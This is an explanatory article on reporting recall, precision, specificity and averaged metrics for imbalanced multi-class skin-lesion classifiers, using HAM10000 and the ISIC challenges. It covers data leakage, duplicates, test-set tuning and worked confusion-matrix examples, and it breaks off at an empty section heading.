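# Reporting recall, precision and specificity for imbalanced multi-class medical image classifiers, and judging small differences between methods

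## Imbalanced image collections and what a results table claims

A diagnostic image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a medical image to one diagnosis from a fixed list. Each diagnosis is called a class, and the classes are mutually exclusive. Researchers train the classifier on images that doctors have already diagnosed, then count how often it picks the right class on other images. They use these counts to produce a results table, usually to argue that a new method beats older ones.

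Medical image collections rarely contain equal numbers of each class, because some conditions are more common than others. This class imbalance complicates every summary score. In the skin-lesion collection used in many of these papers, two in three images show ordinary moles. A program that labeled every image a mole would be right 67% of the time and would miss every cancer.

### HAM10000 and the collections after it

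That collection is HAM10000, short for "Human Against Machine with 10000 training images". Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018) described it in *The HAM10000 dataset*. Its 10,015 images span about 20 years and come from a university hospital in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. All are dermatoscopic (or dermoscopic) images, taken through a magnifier that suppresses reflections from the skin. *CAMEO* (2026), a study of fairness in skin diagnosis, uses HAM10000, which it describes as the most widely used public benchmark for classifying skin lesions.

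The table below lists the collection's seven classes with their usual abbreviations. The last column shows how many images of each class would be in a test set of 2,003 images, one fifth of the collection, if the class proportions stayed the same.

| Class | What it is | Images | Share | In one fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole (nv) | benign growth of pigment cells | 6,705 | 66.9% | 1,341 |
| Melanoma (mel) | malignant tumour of pigment cells | 1,113 | 11.1% | 223 |
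| Benign keratosis (bkl) | "senile warts", sun spots and related lesions | 1,099 | 11.0% | 220 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (bcc) | cancer that rarely spreads but destroys tissue locally | 514 | 5.1% | 103 |
| Actinic keratosis and early carcinoma (akiec) | non-invasive lesions that may become invasive cancer | 327 | 3.3% | 65 |
| Vascular lesion (vasc) | angiomas, bleeding under the skin and the like | 142 | 1.4% | 28 |
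| Dermatofibroma (df) | benign fibrous lump | 115 | 1.1% | 23 |

The collection has 58 images of moles for every image of a dermatofibroma. It has fewer lesions than images because many lesions were photographed more than once. Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024), in *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, counted 7,470 lesions, of which 1,956 have two or more images.

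The evidence behind the diagnoses varies. Pathologists confirmed 53.3% of them from tissue. For the rest, Tschandl and colleagues relied on follow-up visits without change, agreement between two experts, or confocal microscopy, which images living skin at close to the level of single cells. The image sources also differ by class. A single follow-up system in Vienna supplied 3,720 of the 6,705 moles, while 295 of the 327 images in the akiec class came from the Queensland practice. A classifier could therefore get part of its score by recognizing the look of a camera or a clinic, and accuracy on HAM10000 alone would not reveal this.

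Larger and newer collections exist, most of them available through the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), whose archive now holds more than 500,000 public images. The mix of diagnoses varies widely between collections. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that moles make up 34% of its version of BCN20000, a collection from Barcelona, and 67% of HAM10000. The training set for ISIC's 2019 challenge combines images from both. *Integrating features of radiomics and CNN models for early skin cancer detection* counts 12,875 moles and 253 vascular lesions among its 25,331 images.

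*MILK10k* (2025) introduced 10,480 images of 5,240 lesions, with one close-up and one dermatoscopic photograph of each. Doctors had biopsied or removed 95.7% of the lesions, so the labels are much more reliable than those of HAM10000. The classes are more imbalanced, however. In the 4,192 lesions that *JI-ADF* (2026) uses for training, basal cell carcinoma has 2,017 cases and "other malignant proliferations" has seven. *Derm1M* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is far larger, with 1,029,761 image-text pairs covering 390 skin conditions. Some researchers remove the imbalance on purpose. ISIC-DICM-17K, which ISIC also distributes, has 8,530 melanoma images and 8,530 others. This balance makes scores easier to interpret, but melanoma does not make up half of the lesions seen in any clinic.

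### From a collection to a predicted class

Before training, researchers split an image collection into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, and the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which version of the network to keep. They should use the test set, or test split, for neither purpose, because a network tends to perform better on the images it was tuned to than on new ones. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) splits HAM10000 this way, with 6,008 images for training, 2,003 for validation and 2,004 for testing.

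Training is partly random because at least some of the weights usually start from random values and the images arrive in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. A run is one complete training from one seed, followed by one evaluation. With a different seed, the same method ends with somewhat different weights and assigns some of the test images to a different class.

How the network reaches a decision determines which images those are. For each image, it produces one raw score per class. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The value for class k is exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where z_k is the raw score for class k and the sum runs over all classes. The network predicts the class with the highest value, even if that value is not high. If melanoma gets 0.38, mole 0.35 and the other five classes share the remaining 0.27, the prediction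 is melanoma, just as it would be if melanoma had received 0.99. But with 0.38 and 0.35 so close, a slight change in the network's weights could change the prediction to mole.

Predicting the class with the highest value is a convention, and competitions have not always stated it clearly. In the forum thread *Metric for the Task 3 / Lesion Diagnosis*, entrants to the 2018 ISIC challenge asked how confidences with a cut-off of 0.5 could yield one class per image. The organisers answered that they would take the class with the highest confidence and apply no cut-off. ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* instead counts every class with a value of 0.5 or more as predicted, so a lesion can receive several diagnoses or none. The same network can score differently under the two rules.

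### How the ISIC challenges scored entries

Three measures describe how a classifier performs on the test images for each class. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of images truly in the class that the classifier assigns to it. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of images assigned to the class that truly belong to it. Specificity is the share of images outside the class that the classifier does not assign to it.

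Recall, precision and specificity can differ sharply for a rare class. An organiser of the 2018 challenge posted preliminary per-class scores in the forum thread *Results announcement*. For dermatofibroma, the winning entry had a recall of 93.2%, a specificity of 97.6% and a precision of 53.9%. It found nearly all the dermatofibromas, but almost half of the images it assigned to that class showed something else. Specificity was still high because these errors were few compared with the well over a thousand images of other lesions.

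The 2018 challenge ranked entries by the mean of the seven recalls, also known as balanced accuracy. Teams trained on HAM10000 and were scored on 1,512 test images whose diagnoses the organisers withheld. Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues (2019) explained in *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* that the mixture of diagnoses in the data may not match the mixture in practice, and that melanoma in particular is over-represented. Plain accuracy would reward a classifier for fitting the mixture in the data. For clinical reasons, ISIC also wanted to reward a correct specific diagnosis, which it considered closer to how one would evaluate a dermatologist. Earlier challenges had focused on detecting melanoma, which amounts to deciding whether to take a biopsy.

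The choice of metric determined the winner. The first-placed entry had a mean recall of 88.5% and an accuracy of 85.1%, while the fourth-placed entry had a mean recall of 85.6% and an accuracy of 89.6%. Ranking by accuracy would have put the fourth-placed entry well ahead of the first.

In 2019 ISIC kept mean recall and added a ninth category, "none of the others", for conditions absent from the training data. That category made up 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, but it carried the same weight in the score as any other. In *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022) reported that the best algorithm scored 63.6% overall, 82.0% on the test images from HAM10000 and 58.8% on those from Barcelona,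 which the organisers had designed to be closer to clinical reality. A score on HAM10000 is thus a poor guide to the score on another hospital's images, even under a measure chosen to remove the effect of class proportions.

### Reading a results row

Outside the challenges, researchers choose their own measures. The usual table has a row for each method and a column for each measure, with the best value in each column in bold. In *ZACP*, a July 2026 paper, the new model's row is in bold, with an accuracy of 0.959 on HAM10000 against 0.947 for the best competing model. Some of the competing models' figures come from earlier papers, so the models may not have been tested on the same images.

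Another row from 2026, in *An automated framework to classify skin lesions*, contains the measures that concern most readers. It describes one division of the data into training and test images:

| Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Differences between such rows need a unit. A rise from 76% to 78% is an increase of two percentage points, a relative increase of 2.6%, or an 8.3% reduction in the error rate, which falls from 24% to 22%. If an author writes "an 8% improvement" without saying of what, the reader has to guess. *Hybrid deep feature fusion and ensemble learning for multi-class skin lesion classification* reports that replacing one final classifier with another raised accuracy from 0.8945 to 0.9049 on 1,503 test images, and describes this as a "marginal yet consistent improvement". The gain is 1.04 percentage points, or about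 16 images.

In a rare class, a single image can change recall by more than one percentage point. With 23 dermatofibromas in the test set, recall for that class can change only in steps of 4.3 points.

A row like the one above leaves open which average produced each number. Seven classes have seven recalls, and the single figure may count every class equally, count every image equally, or weight the classes by size. Under imbalance these can lie far apart. Sometimes no average fits. The same paper's results by class, on 1,400 test images, imply that the lowest of the seven specificities is melanoma's, at about 92%. An average cannot fall below the smallest value that goes into it, so the 85% in the table must be something other than an average of specificities. (The test set also has 202 dermatofibromas, where HAM10000 has 115 in all, so some must be copies, altered versions or images from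 elsewhere.)

The row also doesn't show how much the numbers would change with different test images. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Explainable AI* (2026) tests on 1,502 images from HAM10000, of which 18 are dermatofibromas. Classifying one more of those 18 correctly would raise recall for the class by 5.6 percentage points and mean recall over the seven classes by 0.8. A different sample of patients could easily include one or two harder or easier cases. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that more than half of the papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading conference on medical image computing, reported no measure of uncertainty.

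The score could also rise or fall without any change to the method, because another seed would give the model different weights and another split would change both the training and test images. This variation can't be measured from a single run on a single split, since computing a spread takes at least two scores.

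## Dividing the images so that the test set stands for new patients

A test score should predict how well a classifier will do on new patients. It can do so only if researchers keep all of the test patients' images out of training. HAM10000 has no predefined split, as *CosSIF* (2023) notes, so each team makes its own, and nothing ensures that the team separates the images by patient.

The researcher first groups the images by patient, or by lesion where the patient is unknown, and then searches for copies not identified in the records. The researcher assigns whole groups to the training, validation and test sets so that each class has about the same share in all three (stratification), saves the list of test images, and does not use those images until every decision about the model is final. The researcher may copy or alter images to even out the classes, but only after the split and only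 in the training set.

### Grouping by patient or lesion

The common shortcut is to shuffle the image files and put, say, 80% of them in the training set and the rest in the test set. According to counts by Abhishek and colleagues, 4,501 of the 10,015 images in HAM10000 show a lesion that appears in at least one other image. If one image of a pair lands in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training set. The network can then classify the test image correctly by matching the lesion's outline, a hair or the lighting to the labelled training image, which it can't do for a new patient, whose lesions are not in the training set.

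Grouping by patient is stricter than grouping by lesion, because one person's lesions share the same skin and often the same camera and clinic. It matters most where patients contribute many images, as in ISIC's 2020 training set, which has 33,126 images from only 2,056 patients (Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues, 2022, *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*). For HAM10000, grouping by lesion seems to be nearly as good. *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2025) compared the two groupings on HAM10000 and two other skin collections, and the patient-grouped scores fell within the spread of three lesion-grouped splits. In one of the collections, that spread was about 1.4 percentage points of mean recall, so the comparison could have missed a one-point difference.

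Stratifying whole groups works only approximately, because groups differ in size and may contain several diagnoses. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (Rahman and Bagci, 2026) divides dental X-rays by patient, and 1,293 of its 3,243 patients have teeth in more than one class.

A paper that uses an ungrouped split usually gives the number of images in each set but not the number of lesions or patients. Anyone who has the file lists can look for lesion or patient identifiers that occur in more than one set. Truong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this for an existing split of HAM10000 in *Less Is More* and found 765 lesions with images in more than one set.

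Abhishek and colleagues found the same fault in DermaMNIST, a popular version of HAM10000 with small images and a fixed split. In that split, 641 lesions had images in both the training and the test set. They repaired it by moving the affected test images, 778 of 2,005, into the training set. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, then rose from 75.4% to 84.7%, although removing the overlap might be expected to lower it. But the repaired version also has more training images, a different test set and sharper pictures, and Abhishek and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures. Their audit measures the overlap but not its effect on accuracy.

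### How much an ungrouped split inflates scores

Measuring the inflation requires splitting the same images in two ways, one grouped by patient and one not, and keeping everything else as similar as possible. Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, trained four networks this way on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients with three types of tumour. They divided the slices into five folds, parts that take turns as the test set, and gave the folds the same sizes and class counts under both splits. Mean recall was 3.2 to 4.6 percentage points higher when a patient's slices could appear in both the training and test sets; for ResNet50, it was 98.2% instead of 93.9%. A search for duplicates would not have detected this overlap, because the collection has no identical images.

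Li and Oluwadare also kept the test images fixed and replaced some training images with either other slices from the test patients or slices of the same class from other people. The test patients' own slices raised ResNet50's mean recall by 5.9 points in one fold and by 0.2 in another, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which patients are in the test set. The experiment can't separate the effect of a patient's anatomy from the effect of how the scanner makes the images look.

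Two other studies from 2026 also found higher performance when images from the same patient could appear in both the training and test sets. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (Albzour, 2026) used 10,661 images of blood cells from 73 people to separate leukaemia cells from normal ones. Two simple classifiers had an AUROC (the chance that a random malignant cell gets a higher score than a random normal one) of about 0.92 with random folds and 0.88 with patient-grouped folds. The gap was smaller for eye photographs in *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), where having a patient's other eye in the training set raised the average AUROC by 1.2 points.

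Some reported effects are much larger. Ullah and colleagues cite a brain MRI study in which random splitting inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%, and *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites a study of tissue images in which the inflation reached 41 percentage points. The effect probably grows with the number of images per patient and with how similar those images are. It is also limited by the accuracy without leakage, since a network that scores 94% without leakage can gain at most six percentage points.

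A small change in scores after removing near-copies from the test set does not show that the scores would hold for new patients. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026) report that 28.8% of the test images in a widely used brain MRI collection have a near-copy in the training set. Removing those test images changed mean recall by less than one point on average, but they did not retrain the networks. Of the test images that they could trace to a patient, 95.5% share that patient with the training set, so the remaining test images were still far from independent of the training images.

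A comparison between two methods may still be fair if both use the same leaky split. In Li and Oluwadare's first experiment, the best network under the grouped split came second under the ungrouped one, but the margins were within the range of chance and the reversal did not recur with new seeds or splits. The clearer danger is comparing a new method's ungrouped score with an older method's grouped score. A gap of three to five points from the split alone would hide the gains that most papers report or be mistaken for them.

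### Duplicates that the records miss

Lesion identifiers also contain errors. Abhishek and colleagues scored the similarity of every pair of images in HAM10000. Among the 1,000 most similar pairs, they inspected those with different lesion identifiers and found 18 that showed the same lesion. Merging the images under both identifiers into one group before splitting the dataset fixes this.

Eighteen pairs hardly matter among 10,015 images, but combining collections creates far more duplicates. Cassidy and colleagues deleted 14,310 of the 71,372 training images in the ISIC challenges from 2016 to 2020. Of the deleted images, 10,015 were HAM10000, which made up the 2018 training set and was included in full in later ones. They found few identical files within a single year, at most 433, in the 2020 training set. Of the 35 prominent papers they surveyed, 22 used several datasets and only five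 mentioned removing duplicates.

*An interpretable imbalanced semi-supervised deep learning framework for improving differential diagnosis* (2022) reports that average accuracy on ISIC data fell from 97.9% to 94.1% after such a clean-up. The clean-up also removed 11,542 images from the training sets, so leakage may not explain the whole drop.

Automatic matching needs a human check. A common tool, the perceptual hash, gives similar-looking images similar short codes. X-rays of the same body part look alike, so in tests by Vangala and colleagues, a standard hash flagged 93% of a chest X-ray test set as copies, although stricter checks found none. Comparing shrunken images pixel by pixel worked better.

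### Oversampling before the split and rebalanced test sets

Researchers often balance the classes by copying images of the rare ones (oversampling) or adding mirrored, rotated or recoloured versions (augmentation). This is legitimate inside the training set, though it doesn't always help. When Truong and colleagues added three altered versions of every training image that did not show a mole, mean recall was 66.5%, compared with 66.7% without them.

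Balancing the classes before the split puts versions of the same image in both the training and test sets. In HAM10000, matching the number of moles takes about 58 versions of each of the 115 dermatofibroma images. A random 80/20 split then puts around 46 of each image's versions in the training set and 12 in the test set. Recall for dermatofibroma therefore mostly measures whether the network recognizes images it was trained on.

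A rare class with more test images than the collection could supply reveals this error. *An automated framework to classify skin lesions* is a likely case. Its test set has 202 dermatofibromas, almost exactly one seventh of the 1,400 images, as one would expect if someone had balanced the seven classes before splitting. Mirrored copies are another sign. *From benchmark to user* examined the collection behind a tool for oral health screening and found near-copies in the training set for 259 of 1,500 test images. More than half of the 259 matched only after flipping or rotating. Dropping all 259 left the tool's score almost unchanged, so the presence of copies doesn't by itself show that a score is too high.

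It is also possible to even out a test set without copying anything, by discarding images of the common classes. Nothing leaks in that case, but some of the scores change their meaning:

- **Recall** keeps its meaning, because it depends only on images that truly belong to the class.
- **Accuracy** becomes identical to mean recall.
- **Specificity** can shift, because the mix of other classes changes. Moles are 68% of the images that aren't dermatofibromas in a natural test set and one sixth in an even one.
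- **Precision** usually rises for rare classes, often by a lot.

The winning entry of the 2018 ISIC challenge, with its precision of 53.9% for dermatofibroma, shows the size of the last effect. On a test set with 100 images of each class, the same recall (93.2%) and specificity (97.6%) would mean 93 dermatofibromas found and about 14 of the 600 other images wrongly added to them. Precision would be 87%, with no improvement in the classifier. (The next section gives the formula that links precision to prevalence.)

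On a test set that is half melanoma, pure guessing gives a precision of 50% for melanoma, which looks respectable. Cassidy and colleagues trained 19 networks on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions but tested them on the 2017 ISIC test set, where most lesions are not melanomas. The networks ranked lesions little better than chance, and their precision for melanoma was between 16% and 22%.

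If the rows of a confusion matrix have equal totals, or accuracy matches mean recall to the last digit, the test set has been rebalanced. The table is then acceptable evidence about recall, but its precision would not hold in a clinic, where the classes are not equally common.

### Settings chosen on the test set

Training produces a candidate network after each pass through the images (an epoch), and more for each setting the researcher tries. Their scores on any set of images differ partly by chance, so choosing the candidate with the best test score gives a score that is too high on average. Suppose 20 candidates are equally good and their test scores vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The highest score will be 1.9 points too high on average. Networks from successive epochs resemble each other, so the real bias is smaller, but it is always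 upward. It also favours the method that its developers tuned the most, which is usually the new one.

Abhishek and colleagues found this error in the original benchmark for Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions. The published code chose the best epoch on the same images that it used for the final result. The collection also had many duplicates, including 1,402 of the 1,425 most similar pairs. After they cleaned the collection and added a separate test set, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 4.7% on images that a dermatologist had verified, but rose from 20.2% to 24.1% on a random split. The training images and settings also changed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of tuning on the test images.

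Readers should be suspicious if a paper describes only two sets, uses "validation" and "test" interchangeably, or reports the "best epoch" without saying which images determined it. A missing validation set does not prove that there was an error. Li and Oluwadare had none, but they did not have to choose an epoch because they trained every network for ten epochs and always scored it after the last.

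Freezing the test set is easy to document. Truong and colleagues stored their list of files with a cryptographic hash, a code that changes if anyone alters the list. Publishing the list also lets other teams test on the same images.

### How many rare cases to hold back

HAM10000 has only 115 images of dermatofibromas and 142 of vascular lesions, so each one used for testing leaves one fewer for training. The table shows how many images different splits leave.

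| Training / validation / test | Dermatofibromas for training | Dermatofibromas for testing | Vascular lesions for testing | Effect of one dermatofibroma on its class recall | Effect on mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 10 / 10 | 92 | 12 | 14 | 8.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 70 / 15 / 15 | 80 | 17 | 22 | 5.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 60 / 20 / 20 | 69 | 23 | 28 | 4.3 points | 0.6 points |
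| 50 / 20 / 30 | 57 | 35 | 43 | 2.9 points | 0.4 points |

These counts flatter the test set, because images of one lesion are not independent cases. The test set of *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* has 2,004 images but 1,495 lesions. At that ratio, 23 dermatofibroma images show about 17 lesions. (A later section covers confidence intervals for such clustered images.)

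Increasing the test share from 20% to 30% adds 12 dermatofibromas to the test set and takes 12 of 69 away from training. This is often a good trade when the aim is to show a difference of a point or two between methods, since both methods train on the same smaller set. It may not be when the aim is to build the best possible classifier. Five-fold cross-validation avoids part of this trade-off by testing on every image once, but it requires training each method five times. With a 10% test share, a claim about the rarest classes rests on a dozen images, and changing how the scores are averaged does not make up for the small sample.

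### What an external test set adds

A grouped split estimates the score for new patients from the same sources. An external test set, with images from another clinic or period, shows whether the score holds when the source changes. The drop can be larger than any caused by leakage. Albzour's two simple classifiers had an AUROC of 0.88 with grouped folds but 0.74 and 0.78 on a separate set of 28 people. Although that set has 1,867 images, it has too few people for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for Albzour's best network, a different model, runs from 0.77 to 0.93.

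Abhishek and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on all of HAM10000, a skin lesion dataset, and tested it on the official 2018 ISIC test images. Accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 84.7% on the repaired internal test set.

Sometimes the loss is slight. Rahman and Bagci trained on X-rays from one Bangladeshi clinic and tested on X-rays from another, in both directions. The class-averaged F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 97.9% by 0.5 points in one direction and 1.1 in the other. Both clinics used the same equipment, so this tested performance on new patients but not on new devices. In one direction, recall for tooth decay was 88%, against 94% in the internal test, and it varied widely between seeds, which the average did not show.

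An external test set must not share images with the training data. HAM10000, for example, is not an external test set for a model trained on ISIC's 2019 data, because that data includes HAM10000 images. *Early-Stage Melanoma Benchmark Dataset* compared its new test collection with the ISIC challenge data and removed 146 duplicates that shared an identifier, then found another 33 by image matching.

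## Computing the scores for each class and averaging them

Accuracy, recall, precision and specificity all come from the same table of counts, the confusion matrix. It has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each test image adds one to a single cell. The counts in the matrix below are invented, but each row adds up to the size of its class in a 2,003-image test set with the same class proportions as HAM10000. The errors follow a plausible pattern, in which the classifier mostly mistakes melanomas for moles.

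| True class | nv | mel | bkl | bcc | akiec | vasc | df | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole (nv) | 1,261 | 45 | 25 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1,341 |
| Melanoma (mel) | 55 | 145 | 15 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 223 |
| Benign keratosis (bkl) | 28 | 15 | 165 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 220 |
| Basal cell carcinoma (bcc) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 82 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 103 |
| Actinic keratosis (akiec) | 2 | 4 | 9 | 7 | 42 | 0 | 1 | 65 |
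| Vascular lesion (vasc) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 24 | 0 | 28 |
| Dermatofibroma (df) | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 23 |
| Predicted total | 1,357 | 214 | 219 | 103 | 60 | 27 | 23 | 2,003 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal and add up to 1,735, so accuracy is 1,735 / 2,003 = 86.6%. The other 268 images were misclassified.

Some authors put the predicted classes in the rows instead, as Opitz (2024) does in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Reading a matrix the wrong way round swaps recall and precision for every class. A reader can usually tell which way round it is by checking whether the row totals or the column totals match the known class sizes. Other authors, including Rahman and Bagci, divide each row by its total before printing the matrix. The diagonal then shows the recalls, but a reader needs the class sizes to work out the precisions.

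A confusion matrix can also count lesions instead of images. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* evaluates results both ways. When a lesion has several images, the paper averages each class's probability across those images and predicts the class with the highest average. The two matrices have different totals, so their scores are not interchangeable.

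### One class against the rest

Recall, precision and specificity each compare one class with everything else. For melanoma, the researcher treats the other six classes as a single group and sorts the images into four counts:

- **True positives (TP)** are melanomas that the classifier predicts as melanoma: 145.
- **False negatives (FN)** are melanomas that it predicts as something else: 223 − 145 = 78.
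- **False positives (FP)** are other lesions that it predicts as melanoma: 214 − 145 = 69.
- **True negatives (TN)** are all remaining images: 2,003 − 145 − 78 − 69 = 1,711.

A true negative need not be a correct diagnosis. The 28 benign keratoses that the classifier calls moles are true negatives for melanoma, since they neither are melanomas nor receive that label. The scores follow:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 145 / 223 = 65.0%
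- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 145 / 214 = 67.8%
- Specificity = TN / (TN + FP) = 1,711 / 1,780 = 96.1%

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR / (P + R), which lies closer to the lower of the two. In counts it is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives 290 / 437 = 66.4% for melanoma. A more general form, (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R), gives recall more influence when β is above one. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) sets β to 2, on the grounds that a missed lesion is worse than a false alarm. With β = 2, the score for melanoma is 65.6%.

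The same steps for the other classes give the full set:

| Class | Recall | Precision | F1 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 94.0% | 92.9% | 93.5% | 85.5% |
| Melanoma | 65.0% | 67.8% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Benign keratosis | 75.0% | 75.3% | 75.2% | 97.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 79.6% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 98.9% |
| Actinic keratosis | 64.6% | 70.0% | 67.2% | 99.1% |
| Vascular lesion | 85.7% | 88.9% | 87.3% | 99.8% |
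| Dermatofibroma | 69.6% | 69.6% | 69.6% | 99.6% |

"Accuracy" for a single class is ambiguous. Taken literally, it is (TP + TN) / N, where N is the number of test images. By this formula, the accuracy for melanoma is 92.7%, although the classifier misses a third of the melanomas. The mean of the seven class accuracies is 96.2%, almost ten points above the classifier's overall accuracy of 86.6%. *L-VITeX* (2024), a paper on recognizing terrain, gives (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) as its formula for accuracy over several classes, which would also give 96.2% if applied to the pooled counts of the example. Other papers put recall in a column headed "accuracy". *An automated framework to classify skin lesions* reports a class accuracy of 45.55% and a recall of 46% for benign keratosis, whose one-against-rest accuracy would be about 91%.

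The counts should also cover every test image. Islam and Ferdouse (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Explainable Ensemble Deep Learning Framework for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Classification*, score their classifier only on images where its highest probability is at least 0.7, which leaves 1,508 images of HAM10000, about three quarters of the original test set. Their table gives a recall of 92% for melanoma, or 138 of 150. (The text gives 0.86, which is the F1 score in the table.) A stratified fifth of HAM10000 contains about 223 melanomas, so the classifier correctly identified only about 62% of them and referred roughly 73 to a dermatologist. Referring doubtful cases is a sensible design, but the 92% isn't comparable with the recall of a classifier scored on every image.

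### How precision changes with prevalence

Bayes' rule shows how far precision depends on how common melanoma is. If π is the prevalence, then:

precision = (recall × π) / (recall × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π))

In the example, π is 223 / 2,003 = 11.1%, and the formula gives a precision of 67.8%, the same as the matrix. If only 1% of the lesions in a clinic are melanomas, 10,000 lesions include 100 melanomas, of which the classifier finds 65. It also wrongly predicts melanoma for 3.9% of the other 9,900 lesions, or 384. Precision is then 65 / (65 + 384), about 14.5%. The same classifier would have a precision of 47% at a prevalence of 5%, and 94% on a test set that is half melanoma.

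The calculation assumes that recall and specificity stay the same in the clinic, but specificity depends on the mix of non-melanoma lesions. The example classifier mistakes 3.4% of moles and 6.8% of benign keratoses for melanomas. At 1% prevalence, precision would be 16.4% if all the non-melanoma lesions in the clinic were moles and 8.8% if they were all benign keratoses. Recall might also change, for instance if the clinic sees earlier melanomas that are harder to recognize.

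Opitz describes a way to avoid the assumption about the mix. The researcher runs the classifier on unlabelled images from the clinic and divides recall × π by the share it predicts as melanoma. If the classifier predicts melanoma for 8% of the clinic's images and the prevalence is 1%, precision is about 8.1%. This still requires an estimate of the prevalence and a recall that also holds at the clinic. Precision on one collection can't be used to predict recall on another, so a paper that prints only precision and F1 is much less useful to a clinic than one that prints the recall for each class.

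### Macro, micro and weighted averages

There are three common ways to combine the seven values of each score into one. In the definitions below, K is the number of classes and n_k is the number of images that truly belong to class k.

- **The macro average** is the plain mean of the K class scores. Every class counts equally.
- **The micro average** first adds up the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives of all classes, then applies the formula once to the totals.
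- **The weighted average** multiplies each class score by n_k / N before adding. In the example, moles receive 67% of the weight and dermatofibromas 1%.

| Score | Macro | Micro | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76.2% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Precision | 77.7% | 86.6% | 86.4% |
| F1 | 77.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% |
| Specificity | 96.6% | 97.8% | 89.4% |

All twelve numbers come from the same 2,003 predictions. The ten-point gap between macro and weighted recall is several times larger than the improvements most papers report, so comparing one paper's macro average with another's weighted average can't show which method is better.

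Five of these numbers contain no information beyond accuracy. The reason is that each image has exactly one true class and one predicted class.

Micro recall equals accuracy because both are the number of correct predictions divided by the number of images, N. The pooled true positives are the correct predictions, and each image is either a true positive or a false negative for its true class, so the pooled denominator TP + FN is N.

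*Micro precision and micro F1 equal accuracy.* Each image is either a true positive or a false positive for its predicted class, so the pooled denominator TP + FP is also N. Micro precision therefore equals micro recall, and their harmonic mean, micro F1, is the same number.

*Weighted recall equals accuracy.* The recall of class k is TP_k / n_k, and its weight is n_k / N. Multiplying them cancels n_k and leaves TP_k / N. Adding this over all classes gives the number of correct predictions divided by N, which is accuracy.

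*Micro specificity is 1 − (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1).* Each image is a negative for the K − 1 classes it does not belong to, so the pooled denominator TN + FP is (K − 1)N. Each error produces one false positive, in the wrongly predicted class, so there are (1 − accuracy)N false positives. In the example, micro specificity is 1 − 268 / (6 × 2,003) = 97.8%.

These identities hold only if the classifier assigns exactly one class to each image. They fail under a rule like the MILK10k benchmark's, which lets a lesion receive several diagnoses or none.

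Weighted precision does not simplify in the same way, because precision divides by the number of images predicted to be in a class, while the weights use the number that truly belong to it. Weighted precision is still usually close to accuracy when one class dominates.

Macro recall is the accuracy that the classifier would have if every class had the same number of images and kept its current recall. Opitz shows that, of the common averages he examines, only macro recall and its close variants stay the same when the class proportions change. Reweighting the example matrix so that all seven classes were equally common would leave macro recall at 76.2% but raise macro precision from 77.7% to 79.0%. Precision for individual classes would change much more, rising from 69.6% to 93.9% for dermatofibroma and falling from 92.9% to 58.6% for moles. The same classifier can therefore score a percentage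 point differently in macro precision in two papers whose test sets have different class proportions.

The choice of average also determines which improvements are visible. If the classifier recognized 20 more moles, accuracy would rise by 1.0 percentage points and macro recall by 0.2. With five more dermatofibromas, accuracy would rise by 0.25 points and macro recall by 3.1. (The next section discusses which measure to prefer. The sensitivity of macro averages to a few rare images also has a price in precision of measurement: André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, found that they need more test cases than micro averages for reliable confidence intervals.)

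### Why averaged specificity says little

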